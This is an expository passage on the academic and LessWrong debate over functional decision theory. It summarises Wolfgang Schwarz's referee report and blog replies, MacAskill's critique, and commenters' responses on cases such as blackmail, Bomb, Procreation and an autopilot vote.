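Wolfgang Schwarz, a philosopher who defends CDT and had refereed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper, answered on his blog in *More troublesome sequential choices*. He objected that Oesterheld and Conitzer's buyer relies on the probabilities he had before he began to deliberate. On Schwarz's preferred version of CDT, an act is rational only if it has the highest expected value at the moment of choice, when the agent takes into account that he is choosing it. A buyer about to buy the first box should think it is probably empty, so he can't rationally buy it. The same is true of the second box. He can't rationally buy nothing either, because both boxes would then probably be full.

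Schwarz concluded that the buyer should remain undecided. If the seller can't foresee how this indecision will end, the buyer makes a profit on average and has no reason to pay 20 cents on Monday. He does better than a follower of EDT, who buys nothing and so makes no profit. Joyce and Arntzenius proposed a similar treatment of Death in Damascus, in which the agent revises her probabilities until neither option looks better than the other.

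The reply is much weaker if the seller can foresee how the indecision will end. Then no choice is stable, and no state of indecision is either. Schwarz suggested that buying nothing is still intuitively better than buying a box, but he could also understand someone who thought there is no rational advice to give here. In that case, someone who knows he is inclined to do something stupid on Tuesday might be justified in paying the 20 cents as a precaution. Schwarz did not think this was a Dutch book, because the stupid purchase doesn't count as rational under CDT. In another post he admitted that he was not sure what to say about problems with no stable solution.

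Oesterheld and Conitzer had already discussed a view like Schwarz's. They pointed out that the seller could leave both boxes empty whenever she predicts that the buyer will choose at random, in which case choosing at random is no longer a stable solution. Schwarz's reply therefore fully answers them only if the buyer can keep his final choice unpredictable. This may be a minor qualification for a person, but a program whose code the seller has read can't make its choice unpredictable to her without an outside source of randomness.

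Schwarz thought that Gallow, another causal decision theorist, had found a harder case. In *Escaping the Cycle*, Gallow described a problem in which followers of CDT are exploitable and become poor in the long run, but he urged caution before taking this as a refutation. In Schwarz's presentation, an agent picks one of three boxes, A, B or C, and may then pay $60 to swap it for the next one in the cycle. A reliable predictor has foreseen both decisions. She has put nothing in the box she expects the agent to end up with, $100 in the next one, and a $100 debt in the one after that.

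Suppose the agent has taken A. If he swaps, the predictor probably foresaw that he would end up with B, so B contains $0 and A contains the debt. Swapping loses him $60, but keeping A would have lost him $100. If he keeps A, the predictor probably foresaw that too, so A contains $0 and B contains $100. Swapping would have gained him $40. Swapping is $40 better in both cases, so under CDT he pays to swap whichever box he took, and he usually ends up $60 poorer. A follower of EDT keeps the first box and breaks even.

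Gallow compared the agent's earlier and later selves to people who share a pasture and ruin it together, though each acts rationally. Schwarz rejected the comparison because the agent cares only about his total winnings at both stages, and people who all cared only about the total would not ruin the pasture. He thought the case was more like Newcomb's problem. When the predictor expects an agent to pick box A, she puts $0 in it if the agent follows EDT and the debt in it if he follows CDT. The two agents can make the same first choice and still find different contents, so in Schwarz's view their winnings don't show which chose better.

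## A referee report made public: Wolfgang Schwarz on functional decision theory

Schwarz had already questioned in 2018 whether an agent's winnings show that it chose well. He had recently refereed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper on FDT for a philosophy journal he did not name. The paper had been revised once, and he recommended that the editors let Yudkowsky and Soares revise it heavily and resubmit it. The editors rejected it instead, which he thought understandable, since serious problems remained.

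Schwarz normally keeps his referee reports private. He made an exception in *On Functional Decision Theory* because the authors were well known outside academia and he wanted to explain why their theory had gained so little acceptance among philosophers. He thought FDT was wrong but did not consider this a reason to reject the paper, since published arguments rarely convince him. In his view, a paper deserves publication if it makes a significant point, is clearly written, is correctly placed in the literature and supports its main claims with coherent arguments. He thought this one met only the first standard.

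### Paying a blackmailer one dollar

Philosophers have long accepted that people can benefit from being irrational. In Schwarz's example, Donald has an indiscretion to hide and Stormy is thinking of blackmailing him. She will make the threat if she expects him to pay, but not if she expects him to expose her, even though exposing her would hurt him too. On the usual view, Donald should pay once she has threatened him, even though he would have been better off as someone who wouldn't pay. Under FDT, it is rational for him to refuse.

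Schwarz then made refusing to pay look as bad as he could. In his example, a victim can escape ruin by paying a blackmailer $1 once. The victim is certain he will never face a similar situation again, so refusing would deter nobody. The blackmailer predicts people's reactions extremely well but not perfectly, so even a follower of FDT may receive the threat. Schwarz called it "insane" not to pay. Someone disposed to refuse would probably not have been threatened, but this victim already has been and can't change that. MacAskill later built a harsher case with the same structure.

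Yudkowsky and Soares had worked out a similar case in numbers. A blackmailer demands $1,000 and threatens to publish something that would cost the victim $1 million. She threatens everyone who would pay, and by mistake 0.09% of those who would refuse. A follower of FDT compares the average losses:

- Paying: $1,000.
- Refusing: 0.0009 × $1,000,000 = $900.

She therefore refuses, even after receiving the threat. If the error rate were above 0.1%, refusing would cost more than $1,000 on average, so she would pay.

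If the demand is only $1 and ruin still costs $1 million, the same calculation gives a threshold of one error in a million. In October 2022, a commenter named James objected that Schwarz had overlooked this, and that a follower of FDT pays a fallible blackmailer if the demand is small enough. Schwarz agreed that FDT may recommend paying $1, depending on the error rate. But his example needs only one possible blackmailer reliable enough for FDT to recommend refusing, such as one who makes one error in ten million.

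Schwarz admitted that the case was not much of an objection. He found refusing absurd, while Yudkowsky and Soares found paying irrational, and neither side could prove its verdict from neutral premises. He had also called FDT's advice insane in the twin's dilemma and in the problem with transparent boxes. He later withdrew the word "insane" for the twin's dilemma, which he considered tricky, but still thought FDT's advice there was wrong.

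A commenter called D suggested that one-boxing with transparent boxes appeals to people partly because taking both looks greedy. D offered a case without the large prizes, and Schwarz restated it. On Monday Alice gives Fred $20, and on Friday she asks for $9 back, though she has no way to make him pay. She convinces him that she gave him $20 because she had worked out on Monday that FDT would recommend returning the $9, which amused her, and that she would otherwise have given him only $10. If Fred follows FDT, he compares $20 − $9 = $11 with $10 and hands over the $9, although he could keep all $20.

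### What counts as doing better

Yudkowsky and Soares argued for FDT mainly on the grounds that its followers end up with more. In the $1 blackmail case, whether they do depends on whether one counts the average loss among all followers or the loss of the person threatened. Suppose a blackmailer learns of ten million followers of each theory and mistakes one refuser in ten million for a payer. The followers of CDT each pay $1, or $10 million in all. Among the followers of FDT, one person on average is threatened and loses $1 million. The average loss is therefore 10 cents under FDT and $1 under CDT, but the FDT follower who was threatened could have avoided losing $1 million by paying $1.

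Schwarz accepted both ways of counting. Followers of CDT do better than others in the same situation, but followers of FDT often do better if one also counts how seldom they get into bad situations, which is what an engineer would want to know before building an agent. When the commenter artifax pressed the point about averages in January 2019, Schwarz replied that they didn't disagree about the averages among selfish agents. He thought that comparing results across a wide range of decision problems, however the agents came to face them, was a somewhat better test, but said he couldn't prove it.

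Even the engineer's answer depends on the environment, because somebody might offer good options to followers of CDT and bad ones to followers of FDT. Yudkowsky and Soares granted that no theory wins everywhere, and claimed only that FDT appears to do at least as well as its rivals in "fair" problems, where the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on her behaviour in the problem at hand. They had no formal definition of fairness, and in a footnote they described a case that makes it hard to give one, in which someone keeps a copy of an FDT agent and punishes anybody who acts as the copy does. The FDT agent always loses and agents with other theories may win, even though the punishment is for an act, not a theory.

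Schwarz thought the whole dispute was hidden in the word "depends". If it means that the act is evidence about the outcome, EDT often does better than FDT. A defender of CDT would say that Newcomb's problem isn't fair, because the outcome also depends on what is in the opaque box, which the agent can't control. Schwarz could vaguely see a reading on which FDT does best in many fair problems, but he thought that reading had been made to fit FDT.

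He later added an example, which he called Newcomb's Revenge. Schwarz, in *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem*, described a demon who predicts what an agent would do in the ordinary Newcomb's problem and then offers her two different boxes. The transparent one holds $1,000. The opaque one holds $1 million if the demon thinks the agent would take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, and nothing if she thinks the agent would take one. Everybody should take both boxes from this demon, since her prediction was about another problem. If she is right 99% of the time, the average winnings are:

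| What the agent would do in Newcomb's problem | Winnings in Newcomb's problem | Winnings in Newcomb's Revenge |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $990,000 | $11,000 |
| Take both boxes | $11,000 | $991,000 |

An agent who may face either problem does better as a one-boxer only if Newcomb's problem is at least slightly more likely than the other. Schwarz thought nobody could say which is more likely without knowing more about the world.

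The Revenge is unfair by Yudkowsky and Soares's definition, because the prize depends on what the agent would do in a different problem. Schwarz saw no reason to call it less fair than the original Newcomb's problem, since the demon rewards a disposition in both. The definition does mark a real difference, because an agent can win the million through her choice in Newcomb's problem but not through her choice in the Revenge. But an engineer has to plan for every problem the agent will meet, fair or not, so the example still counts against a general claim that FDT agents do better over a lifetime.

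A commenter replied in 2023 that situations like Newcomb's problem are common, because people often decide whether to trust someone by judging her character, whereas vengeful demons are rare. This is a better answer than the appeal to fairness, because it bears on what the engineer needs to know. Schwarz agreed that such situations might be common if people wanted only money, pleasure or shorter prison terms. But real people also care about each other, their integrity and their reputation.

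### An agent with pride, or with concern for others

Schwarz had used this point in 2018. Cases like blackmail and the prisoner's dilemma arise often, and presumably did throughout human evolution, so one might expect evolution to have favoured people who refuse blackmail and cooperate in prisoner's dilemmas. He answered that evolution could have done this by changing what people want, without changing how they decide.

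In his version of the twin's dilemma, Twinky and her clone each get five years in prison if both confess and one year if both stay silent. If only one confesses, she goes free and the other gets ten years. Suppose Twinky minds her clone's years in prison as much as her own. She then cares about the total:

| | Clone stays silent | Clone confesses |
|---|---|---|
| Twinky stays silent | 2 years | 10 years |
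| Twinky confesses | 10 years | 10 years |

Silence is never worse and may be much better, so a follower of CDT who cares about her clone stays silent. Likewise, if Donald is so proud that he would rather ruin both himself and Stormy than give in, he should refuse according to CDT, and a blackmailer who knows this leaves him alone. Schwarz credited the general idea to Brian Skyrms's *Evolution of the Social Contract* and Simon Blackburn's *Ruling Passions*. He would build a successful agent for a world like ours by making it follow CDT and care what happens to others.

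James thought this gave up the distinction between goals and strategies. He compared thought experiments to unit tests, the small checks that programmers run on their code. A theory passes if it picks the strategy that scores highest on the stated goals, and he claimed that only FDT passes every test. He also thought that a designer who adjusts the goals gives up any hope of a provably correct artificial general intelligence. Schwarz replied that FDT was still only a sketch, while CDT and EDT have precise formulations. He added that somebody has to decide what counts as passing, and that by his own standard FDT failed every test in his post.

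James was right that new goals don't help an agent who has the old ones. Schwarz's kind agent also still takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem, which Schwarz accepted because he thought that situation practically never arises. But his proposal does weaken the argument for FDT that people who resist blackmail tend to prosper. Their success isn't evidence that they follow FDT, or that they should.

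### Procreation

Schwarz thought FDT's advice was even stranger when other people's choices depend on its output. In a case he called Procreation, a man is deciding whether to have children. He is sure children would make his life miserable, but he would much prefer a miserable life to never having existed. He has reason to believe that his father faced exactly the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT's output were "no children", there would be a significant chance that the man would never have existed, so under FDT he should have children.

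For example, suppose he values a life without children at 100, a miserable life with them at 90, and not existing at 0. Suppose also that there is a 20% chance that he owes his existence to FDT's output in his father's case.

- Under CDT, having no children is worth 100 and having them is worth 90.
- Under FDT, having no children is worth 0.8 × 100 = 80 and having them is worth 90.

The follower of CDT has no children and lives better.

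Artifax objected that the story is impossible. If the father faced exactly the same choice, so did the grandfather, and so on back to a first ancestor who had no such reason to have children. That ancestor would have had none, so the line would never have existed. James made a related objection, that the father's own existence did not depend on his choice in the way the son's does, so the two choices differ. Schwarz answered that he had claimed only that the son had reason to believe his father faced the same choice, not that the father actually did. This is enough for the calculation, since an agent can only use the beliefs he has. But Yudkowsky and Soares claimed success only for agents with accurate beliefs, so a version in which the son is mistaken would not refute them.

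Another commenter pointed out in January 2022 that the two sons face different problems. Without children, the follower of FDT would not exist, while the follower of CDT would have a good life. Schwarz kept the father's theory fixed and varied only the son's. If the father always follows the same theory as the son, the result reverses, because a father who followed CDT would have had no son. Which theory does better in Procreation therefore depends on what we hold fixed, which is also the disagreement in the blackmail case.

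### Supposing an act and supposing an output

The longest complaint in the referee report was about what an agent should suppose when she weighs an option. In the problem with transparent boxes, the agent may see that the box that might have held the million is empty. A follower of CDT then asks what would happen if she took only that box, and answers that she would get nothing. A follower of FDT asks instead what would happen if FDT's output were "one box", and answers that the predictor would probably have filled the box. Schwarz found that much of the paper treated these as the same question, as though an agent facing an empty box would find a million in it if she took it.

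He gave three reasons against running them together:

1. Stalnaker, Gibbard and Harper, and Joyce all value an act by what would happen if the agent did it. If FDT does the same, it is a version of CDT and not a rival, and the only dispute is over what would happen.
2. Yudkowsky and Soares would then need an argument about what such sentences mean. In ordinary English, someone who took an empty box would get an empty box. The long-run winnings of different agents are irrelevant to this. There is a reading on which one reasons back from the choice to what must have led to it, but it is much less natural, especially if the predictor is not very reliable.
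3. In the blackmail case, refusing scores well because the victim would probably never have received the threat, and so would never have refused anything. FDT therefore values refusing by looking at situations in which nobody refuses. But it is trivially true that if the victim were to refuse, he would refuse.

Schwarz advised Yudkowsky and Soares to drop every claim about what would happen if the agent acted differently, and to refer only to FDT's output. The equation in the public version of May 2018 is consistent with this advice, because the variable it sets is the output. But in that version Yudkowsky and Soares also tell agents to consider that they might have seen different things if their action were different. Schwarz's complaint is about exposition, and a careful revision could have addressed it.

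### Supposing something impossible

Schwarz's next complaint was that FDT needs counterpossibles, conditionals that suppose something impossible, and better wording would not have met it. Mathematicians also suppose impossible things in proofs by contradiction. To prove that there is no largest prime, they suppose there is one and derive an absurdity. Schwarz pointed out that in such proofs they accept "if A were so, B would be so" whenever B follows from A, even when B is a contradiction. If agents reason this way, a follower of FDT is no better off than a program that has already proved what it will choose. If FDT in fact returns "one box", a different output contradicts mathematics, and everything follows from a contradiction. So if FDT returned "two boxes", the opaque box would be empty, but it would also contain a million dollars.

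Yudkowsky and Soares considered the difficulty technical, not philosophical. Mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow if an unproved conjecture were false, even though its falsehood may be impossible. An FDT agent also needs to answer only narrow questions, such as how a predictor's forecast would change. The comparison with mathematicians helps only partly, because they don't know whether the conjecture is true, while a follower of FDT may know what FDT recommends and must still suppose that it recommends something else.

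Schwarz wondered why Yudkowsky and Soares needed an impossible supposition. An agent could suppose "I am the kind of agent who takes one box here", which is an ordinary possibility. The May 2018 version discusses a similar theory, in which the agent asks what would happen if she used a different decision procedure. They replied that the predictor has modelled the procedure she actually uses, so she must still imagine that procedure behaving impossibly. This is not a full answer, because if she were a different kind of agent, the predictor would have modelled that agent instead. The twin's dilemma supports them better, because a twin who supposes only that she is different has no reason to suppose that the other twin is different too.

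Schwarz had two further worries about these suppositions. First, he doubted that an agent's probabilities still obey the rules of probability after she makes such a supposition. She presumably stays certain of basic arithmetic, or she couldn't calculate anything. Arithmetic implies that FDT does not return "two boxes", so she should give that a probability of 1. But she is supposing that FDT does return "two boxes", so she gives that a probability of 1 as well. Her probabilities for a statement and its negation then add up to 2, when they must add up to 1.

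He also asked what else changes when an agent supposes that FDT returns a different output. Suppose FDT returns B in one problem and B′ in another, and an agent in the first problem considers what would happen if it returned A there. If she can't assume that it would still return B′ in the second problem, she may choose A because of what a different act would achieve in that problem. In Yudkowsky and Soares's formula, the answer depends on the graph, which nobody yet knows how to construct.

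### Joyce's theorem and the missing predecessors

Decision theorists also defend their theories with representation theorems, which show that an agent whose preferences meet certain conditions chooses as if she were maximizing expected utility. Joyce proved a very general one in 1999, and Yudkowsky and Soares claimed that it also applies to FDT, because FDT differs from CDT only in how the agent thinks about hypothetical outcomes.

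Schwarz found that FDT appears to break two assumptions at the start of the theorem. Joyce assumes that an agent's probabilities stay coherent when she supposes an act, which is doubtful if she supposes something impossible. He also assumes that she is certain of any act she supposes. In the blackmail case, a victim who supposes that FDT recommends refusing should think he probably never received a threat, and so probably didn't refuse. Schwarz objected that Yudkowsky and Soares claimed a representation theorem without good reason, though he would not have minded a paper without one. The claim is still in the May 2018 version.

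Schwarz also faulted the paper for ignoring its closest predecessors, Justin Fisher's "Disposition-Based Decision Theory" and David Gauthier's book *Morals by Agreement*. Cases like blackmail and the twin's dilemma had led both philosophers to similar proposals. The May 2018 version cites neither work. It does cite a later article by Gauthier, as well as Meacham and Spohn, but barely discusses them. A later post on the EA Forum, *reframing lesswrong style decision theory as commitment*, calls Meacham's theory the closest academic relative of FDT and also compares FDT with Gauthier, Fisher and McClennen. The paper could have made a similar comparison, which would have shown philosophers where FDT belonged in a debate they already knew.

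Schwarz thought the paper's attacks on CDT and EDT were largely unoriginal, superficial or mistaken. For example, Yudkowsky and Soares held that an EDT agent who is certain she will do something must do it, because she can't calculate the value of an act to which she gives zero probability. Schwarz replied that many philosophers think such values can be defined. Even if they can't, he saw no reason why an act with a defined value, however bad, should be preferred to one whose value is undefined.

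### Could the victim be hypothetical?

In January 2019, readers on LessWrong discussed the post in a thread called *On Functional Decision Theory (Wolfgang Schwarz)*. One objected that the blackmail case is logically inconsistent, because a blackmailer who predicts people correctly never threatens someone who will refuse, and a theory need not handle situations that can't arise. Artifax made the same objection on Schwarz's blog. Schwarz answered that none of his predictors was infallible, so a follower of FDT could well receive the threat. Another reader in the thread defended him by pointing out that Yudkowsky and Soares themselves recommend refusing when the blackmailer sometimes errs. The objection therefore fails against the case Schwarz described.

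A user called dxu gave a more ambitious reply, rejecting Schwarz's assumption that once someone is in a situation, it no longer matters how he got there. Although dxu found this assumption intuitive and persuasive, he thought it was false because outcomes can depend on events that never happen. His example was a superintelligence that pays you $500 if it predicts that you would beat Garry Kasparov at chess. The game never takes place, but the money depends on how it would have gone. According to dxu, somebody who receives a blackmail threat may likewise be only a hypothetical version of himself, whose choice the blackmailer is working out. On this view, he is almost certainly real if he pays, but if he refuses, he is probably hypothetical and has spared the real person a threat.

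One reader in the thread considered whether the blackmailer's prediction creates a conscious simulation, so that the victim can't tell whether he is the simulation. But a blackmailer can predict that someone will pay just from how nervous he looks, without simulating anybody. And if there is a simulation that cares about the real person, CDT can recommend refusing too, since the simulation's refusal causes the blackmailer to leave the real person alone.

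The simulation reading gives CDT followers a reason to resist large demands, but rarely a reason to resist a demand for $1. Suppose the victim thinks he is equally likely to be real or simulated, ruin costs $1 million, and the real person would pay if threatened. Refusing a $600,000 demand saves $600,000 if he is simulated and costs him an extra $400,000 if he is real, so under CDT he refuses. If the demand were $1, he would pay unless he was more than 99.9999% sure that he was simulated.

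On the other reading, the victim should doubt whether he exists. The same reader thought this made little sense, and noted that Yudkowsky and Soares never argue for it in their paper. When a commenter named Abir brought dxu's argument to the blog in May 2020, Schwarz replied in much the same way. He was sure that he was real and that nothing he did could make him hypothetical. He could see what dxu probably meant, but he didn't think it was relevant to rational choice, and he found no argument that it was. The chess example shows that money can depend on a game nobody plays, but not that someone who has already received the threat should choose as though he might not have.

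### A puzzle for causal decision theory

D returned in November 2022 with a case that troubled Schwarz more than the defences of FDT had. Three identical autopilots control an aircraft by majority vote, so that the aircraft stays safe if a cosmic ray damages one of them. Each autopilot can work out that the other two will almost certainly agree, in which case its own vote changes nothing. Its vote matters only if the other two disagree. That would mean at least one of them is damaged, and it would then be safer to land at the nearest airport.

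Schwarz rewrote the story with three human pilots who reason from the same data. It seems obvious that they should vote to fly on if damage is very unlikely. EDT recommends this, but CDT seems to recommend that each pilot vote to divert, so the plane would never reach its destination. He called this perplexing and noted that the scenario would be relatively easy to set up in practice. His blog index, *Posts on: Decision Theory*, lists a later post about a version set on a spaceship.

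D expected FDT to do even worse, because an autopilot that models different outputs must also model a different past, which would conflict with its instrument readings. Schwarz thought this was a real worry but wanted a simple example to confirm it. He also said he wasn't sure that AI systems in general should follow CDT. He suggested that if a system is known to work with others, designers might do better to treat it as part of a larger agent and optimize the larger agent.

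### What one report can show

Schwarz's report gives one specialist's reasons in unusual detail, but it is much weaker evidence about philosophers in general, because he is a committed defender of CDT and nobody has published the editors' letter or any other referee's report. The rejection itself means little, since by his account highly ranked philosophy journals accept fewer than 5% of submissions. He denied that the journal rejected the paper because its authors were outsiders, and blamed a presentation that was less clear and accurate than it could have been. The *Journal of Philosophy* later accepted Levinstein and Soares's paper, which fits this explanation, although that paper also had an academic philosopher as co-author.

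Schwarz gave another reason for the theory's poor reception in his reply to James, who had accused him of major mistakes. He wrote that people usually defend FDT with hubris, while academic philosophers value discussions where each side takes the other's arguments seriously. He offered this only as an anecdote. But dxu had written that mainstream philosophers are nearly incapable of noticing their own assumption, and a philosopher who came across FDT through such comments might well have stopped reading.

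One reader with a doctorate in the philosophy of consciousness drew a more favourable conclusion. This reader was most impressed that a philosopher as qualified as Schwarz had thought the paper potentially publishable, having never heard of a non-academic publishing in a good philosophy journal without an academic co-author. An undergraduate with a forthcoming paper was less impressed, and mentioned a friend who had published five or six papers by his second year. The reader replied that those were probably in mediocre journals, and that Yudkowsky and Soares had attempted a new fundamental theory, not a small technical objection to someone else's.

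## MacAskill's critique on LessWrong and the replies

MacAskill posted *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* on LessWrong on 13 September 2019. He criticised Yudkowsky and Soares's paper and wanted to explain why it had not persuaded academics. Carl Shulman, one of his co-authors on the evidentialist's wager, had suggested that a quick, informal note might help to explain why academic decision theorists and the LessWrong community disagreed. MacAskill apologised for writing less carefully than he would in a philosophy paper, described himself as not much of a decision theorist, and asked readers to take his criticism as a sign of respect.

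MacAskill showed a draft to Abram Demski of MIRI and revised it in response, addressing two of Demski's comments before publication. Demski then posted his comments on the draft under the article, along with a shorter reply, and many other readers joined the discussion.

### A bomb in the left box

In MacAskill's best-known case, Bomb, an agent must take one of two open boxes. The right box is empty and costs $100 to take. The left box holds a live bomb, and the agent will burn slowly to death if she takes it. A predictor, now long dead, simulated the agent to find out which box she would take. The predictor put a bomb in Left if the simulation took Right, and otherwise put nothing in it. She makes one error in a trillion trillion (10<sup>24</sup>) predictions. She wrote a note explaining that she had predicted Right and so put the bomb in Left. The agent is the last person in the universe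 and enjoys her life, and nobody will ever predict her choices again.

Under CDT and EDT, she pays $100 and takes Right. She takes Left under FDT, because if her decision procedure returned "Left" here, it would also have returned "Left" in the simulation, so there would be no bomb and she would save $100. MacAskill thought FDT's recommendation was much less plausible than even the worst of those made by CDT or EDT.

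MacAskill argued that FDT breaks a principle he called Guaranteed Payoffs, under which an agent who is certain what the world is like and what each act will bring her should take the act that brings her the most. He expected some readers to object that a good Bayesian is never certain of an empirical fact. He answered that an agent is certain of whatever counts as her evidence, and that a very similar principle would cover agents who are almost certain.

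Let D be the loss, in dollars, that the agent thinks would be as bad as dying. Her expected losses depend on when she works them out:

| | Right | Left |
|---|---|---|
| After she reads the note | $100 | D |
| Before the prediction, as a policy for what to do on reading such a note | $100 | 10<sup>−24</sup> × D |

After she reads the note, Right is better if she values her life at more than $100. Before the prediction, a policy of taking Left is better unless D is more than $10<sup>26</sup>, nearly a trillion times the world's annual economic output. An agent who had faced this choice every second since the Big Bang would have had less than one chance in two million of ever seeing the predictor make a mistake.

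Both calculations are correct, but the two sides disagree about which should guide the agent once she has read the note. MacAskill thought it was clearly the first, because by then she has no uncertainty left that would call for a policy.

### Attacks on the principle

Several commenters answered with Parfit's hitchhiker, a case in which a driver finds a man stranded in the desert and will take him to town only if she predicts that he will pay her $1,000 when they arrive. Once he is in town, he knows he is safe, and paying would only make him $1,000 poorer. Under Guaranteed Payoffs, he should keep the money. But if the driver predicts that he will keep it, she leaves him in the desert.

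Vaniver, who worked at MIRI and had edited the Death in Damascus paper, used a friendlier example. A good predictor offers an agent a bet on a fair coin. She wins $2 if she calls it correctly and owes $1 if she doesn't. She can back out without penalty after losing, but the predictor pays her winnings only if he predicts that she would have paid her losses. A policy of paying is worth 0.5 × $2 − 0.5 × $1 = $0.50, and a policy of backing out is worth nothing. An agent who follows Guaranteed Payoffs backs out after losing, so she can never profit from such a bet.

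Vaniver compared MacAskill's treatment of Bomb to calling the passengers of a crashed plane fools for boarding it, and argued that their decision should be judged by what they knew when they boarded. Vaniver also admitted that the step from considering one's effects to considering every version of oneself needed justification, and that nobody had yet made the case as compelling as it should be.

A user called Zvi was baffled that anyone who took decision theory seriously could accept the principle, and objected that it assumes CDT. That objection is not quite right, because a follower of EDT also takes Right in Bomb and keeps the $1,000 in town. The principle is incompatible with any theory on which an agent may give something up for the sake of outcomes she knows did not happen.

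FDT's supporters had openly recommended such sacrifices when they told agents to take only one of two transparent boxes. Accepting that advice already means rejecting Guaranteed Payoffs, and anyone who disagrees with it had a reason to reject FDT before hearing about the bomb. MacAskill's case mainly gives a more vivid example of what agents can lose by reasoning this way.

One commenter thought the bomb example made FDT look bad unfairly, because people are bad at weighing tiny risks of horrible outcomes. Most people would refuse to press a button that paid them $100 and had one chance in 10<sup>24</sup> of burning them to death. The commenter suggested replacing the bomb with a $1,000 fine and making the predictor less reliable. If she errs 1% of the time, a policy of taking Left costs $10 on average and a policy of taking Right costs $100. An agent who has read the note would still lose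 less by taking Right, so FDT still violates Guaranteed Payoffs, but its advice to take Left no longer looks insane.

Another commenter pointed out that an agent who sees a bomb has probably been misinformed about the predictor, and should take Right. Suppose she values her life at $10 million. If she thinks there is more than a one in 100,000 chance that the story is false and the bomb is there whatever she would do, a policy of taking Left costs more than $100 on average, so under FDT she should also take Right. Hardly anyone could be sure enough of a dead stranger's methods to put the chance lower than that. Readers' conviction that Right is the sensible choice may therefore rest partly on a doubt they are supposed to set aside.

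### Demski's defence from the prior

Demski tried to show that taking Left is optimal in a coherent sense, whether or not MacAskill found that sense attractive. On his view, one should judge a policy by its expected value under the prior, the probabilities that define the problem before the agent observes anything. As Bomb is described, someone who takes Left will almost certainly never meet a bomb. If she does, she is like a gambler who lost a bet with odds of a trillion trillion to one in her favor, and her bad luck doesn't show that she should have refused the bet.

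Demski supported this with a rule that anyone stating a decision problem in a thought experiment should also give a definite way of putting agents into it, which he called the problem's "construction". One then scores agents on how they fare under the whole construction. In Bomb, the construction includes the simulation and its error rate. If a philosopher leaves these out and describes only a choice between a bomb and a $100 fee, then under FDT this is a different problem, and the theory recommends paying.

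MacAskill had seen an early version of this defence in Demski's comments and answered it with an example. Suppose an agent expects to prefer an avocado sandwich to a hummus one, then tastes both and finds that she prefers hummus. MacAskill thought that if she judged her options by her prior, she would still have to choose avocado, which is absurd. Demski replied that a policy can specify different actions for different observations. Suppose she was initially 70% sure that she would prefer avocado, and a sandwich is worth 1 to her if she prefers it and 0 if she doesn't. Under her prior, a policy of always taking avocado is worth 0.7, while a policy of taking whichever she turns out to like is worth 1, so she chooses hummus. Choosing a policy by the prior and choosing an act after updating lead to different actions only if something, such as a predictor, responds to what she would do in a situation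 other than her own.

Demski also accepted MacAskill's criticism that the appeal to "fair" problems was weak without a definition. He agreed that the paper had "dropped the ball", because it could have described a simple setting in which fairness has an exact meaning.

He had in mind a one-player game, drawn as a tree that shows every chance event and every choice. In Bomb, the simulated choice and the real one are two points in the tree that look the same to the player, so a single policy covers both. UDT picks the policy with the highest expected value from the root of the tree. Game theorists often also require a policy to be the best one from each later point, but UDT drops this requirement. The tree cannot represent someone who punishes agents for their decision theory, so fairness needs no separate definition.

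Demski's argument answers the sandwich objection and gives a precise meaning to the claim that taking Left is optimal, but it defends UDT. Demski explained that FDT was meant as an umbrella term for several theories and that its vagueness was partly deliberate. He mostly agreed that FDT does better only where it takes the same actions as UDT. His setting leaves out multiplayer games and uncertainty about logic, and Yudkowsky and Soares had concentrated on problems that involve such uncertainty. MacAskill found it striking that their paper never mentions Demski's standard.

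### An agent who cares only about her present self

A supporter of UDT found a version of MacAskill's argument that works, at least for humans. The commenter argued that if the simulated agent sees an empty left box, she naturally takes it. A real agent who sees a bomb then knows that the predictor has made a mistake. She can take Right without changing the prediction, and UDT tells her to do so.

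If the simulated agent also sees a bomb, an agent who sees one can't tell whether she is real or simulated. Suppose she cares only about what happens to her, not to the other version of her. If she is simulated, she will stop existing as soon as she chooses, so her choice makes no difference to her. If she is real, taking Left will burn her to death. She should therefore take Right.

UDT can't represent selfish preferences, because it assigns value to whole histories of the world and doesn't mark which person in them is "me". In effect, it makes an agent care about her copies. The commenter thought this might be a defect in a theory for humans, who plausibly have selfish preferences, but saw no reason to build such preferences into an AI.

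Another commenter replied that even this person would want to bind herself to take Left before opening her eyes. The first commenter answered that she hadn't bound herself, and admitted to having no reply if she now said it was rational to take Right. The second commenter agreed that taking Right would be "rational" for her. This is the closest the commenters came to accepting MacAskill's verdict on Bomb, and their agreement depended on what the agent cares about.

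A defender of FDT later rejected the whole point, arguing that a decision theory doesn't value anything and that the agent's values have to come from elsewhere. The defender gave the example of the twin's dilemma, in which an agent cooperates purely to shorten her own prison sentence. This answers the point well there, because the agent expects to benefit from her twin's matching choice. But a simulated agent who takes Left benefits only the real person, so a purely selfish agent needs some other reason to take it.

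### Predictors who go by nationality

MacAskill next objected that FDT recommends two-boxing in most versions of Newcomb's problem. In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, he imagined a predictor who goes by nationality, because Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take both. She might instead go by the agent's past choices, or paint the transparent box the agent's favourite colour to tempt him. None of these predictors runs anything like the agent's decision procedure, so FDT treats the link between choice and prediction as a mere correlation and recommends taking both boxes. MacAskill thought that the intuition in favour of one-boxing had never depended on how the predictor makes her predictions, and that FDT had therefore lost much of its motivation.

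Most of the replies accepted the verdict and denied that it was a problem. If the predictor puts the million in the box for every Scot and for no English person, an Englishman won't get the million whatever he does, so he may as well take the $1,000. Levinstein and Soares had already made the same point about a predictor who looks at eye colour.

One commenter added that EDT might also recommend two-boxing. An Englishman who knows how the predictor works already knows that the opaque box is empty, and one-boxing wouldn't give him evidence to the contrary. The objection therefore works best if the predictor relies on something the agent doesn't know about himself, such as a gene.

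Demski was more sympathetic and agreed that FDT seemed to two-box more often than its supporters would like. He mentioned formal models in which similar theories fail when the agent can simulate the predictor. But he doubted that one-boxing is always right when the predictor uses such crude methods. He also thought there might be some dependence under FDT in the nationality case. Suppose 10% of Scots read a certain fairy tale as children, and the tale is part of why they take both boxes. If one of these readers supposes that she takes one box instead, she may have to suppose that the others do too. This would slightly change the statistics the predictor relies on, though perhaps not enough to change the prediction.

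MacAskill thought such questions had no answer until someone explained what subjunctive dependence is. He called FDT "not a new decision theory so much as a promissory note". Demski replied that CDT also takes a problem's causal structure as given, without explaining how to discover it. He had also argued that CDT needs counterpossibles, since physics is mathematics and a different physical event would require different mathematics. A commenter objected that a physical model already defines what would follow if its state were suddenly different. Demski agreed and withdrew the argument, one of the few clear changes of mind in the thread.

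### Sudden jumps

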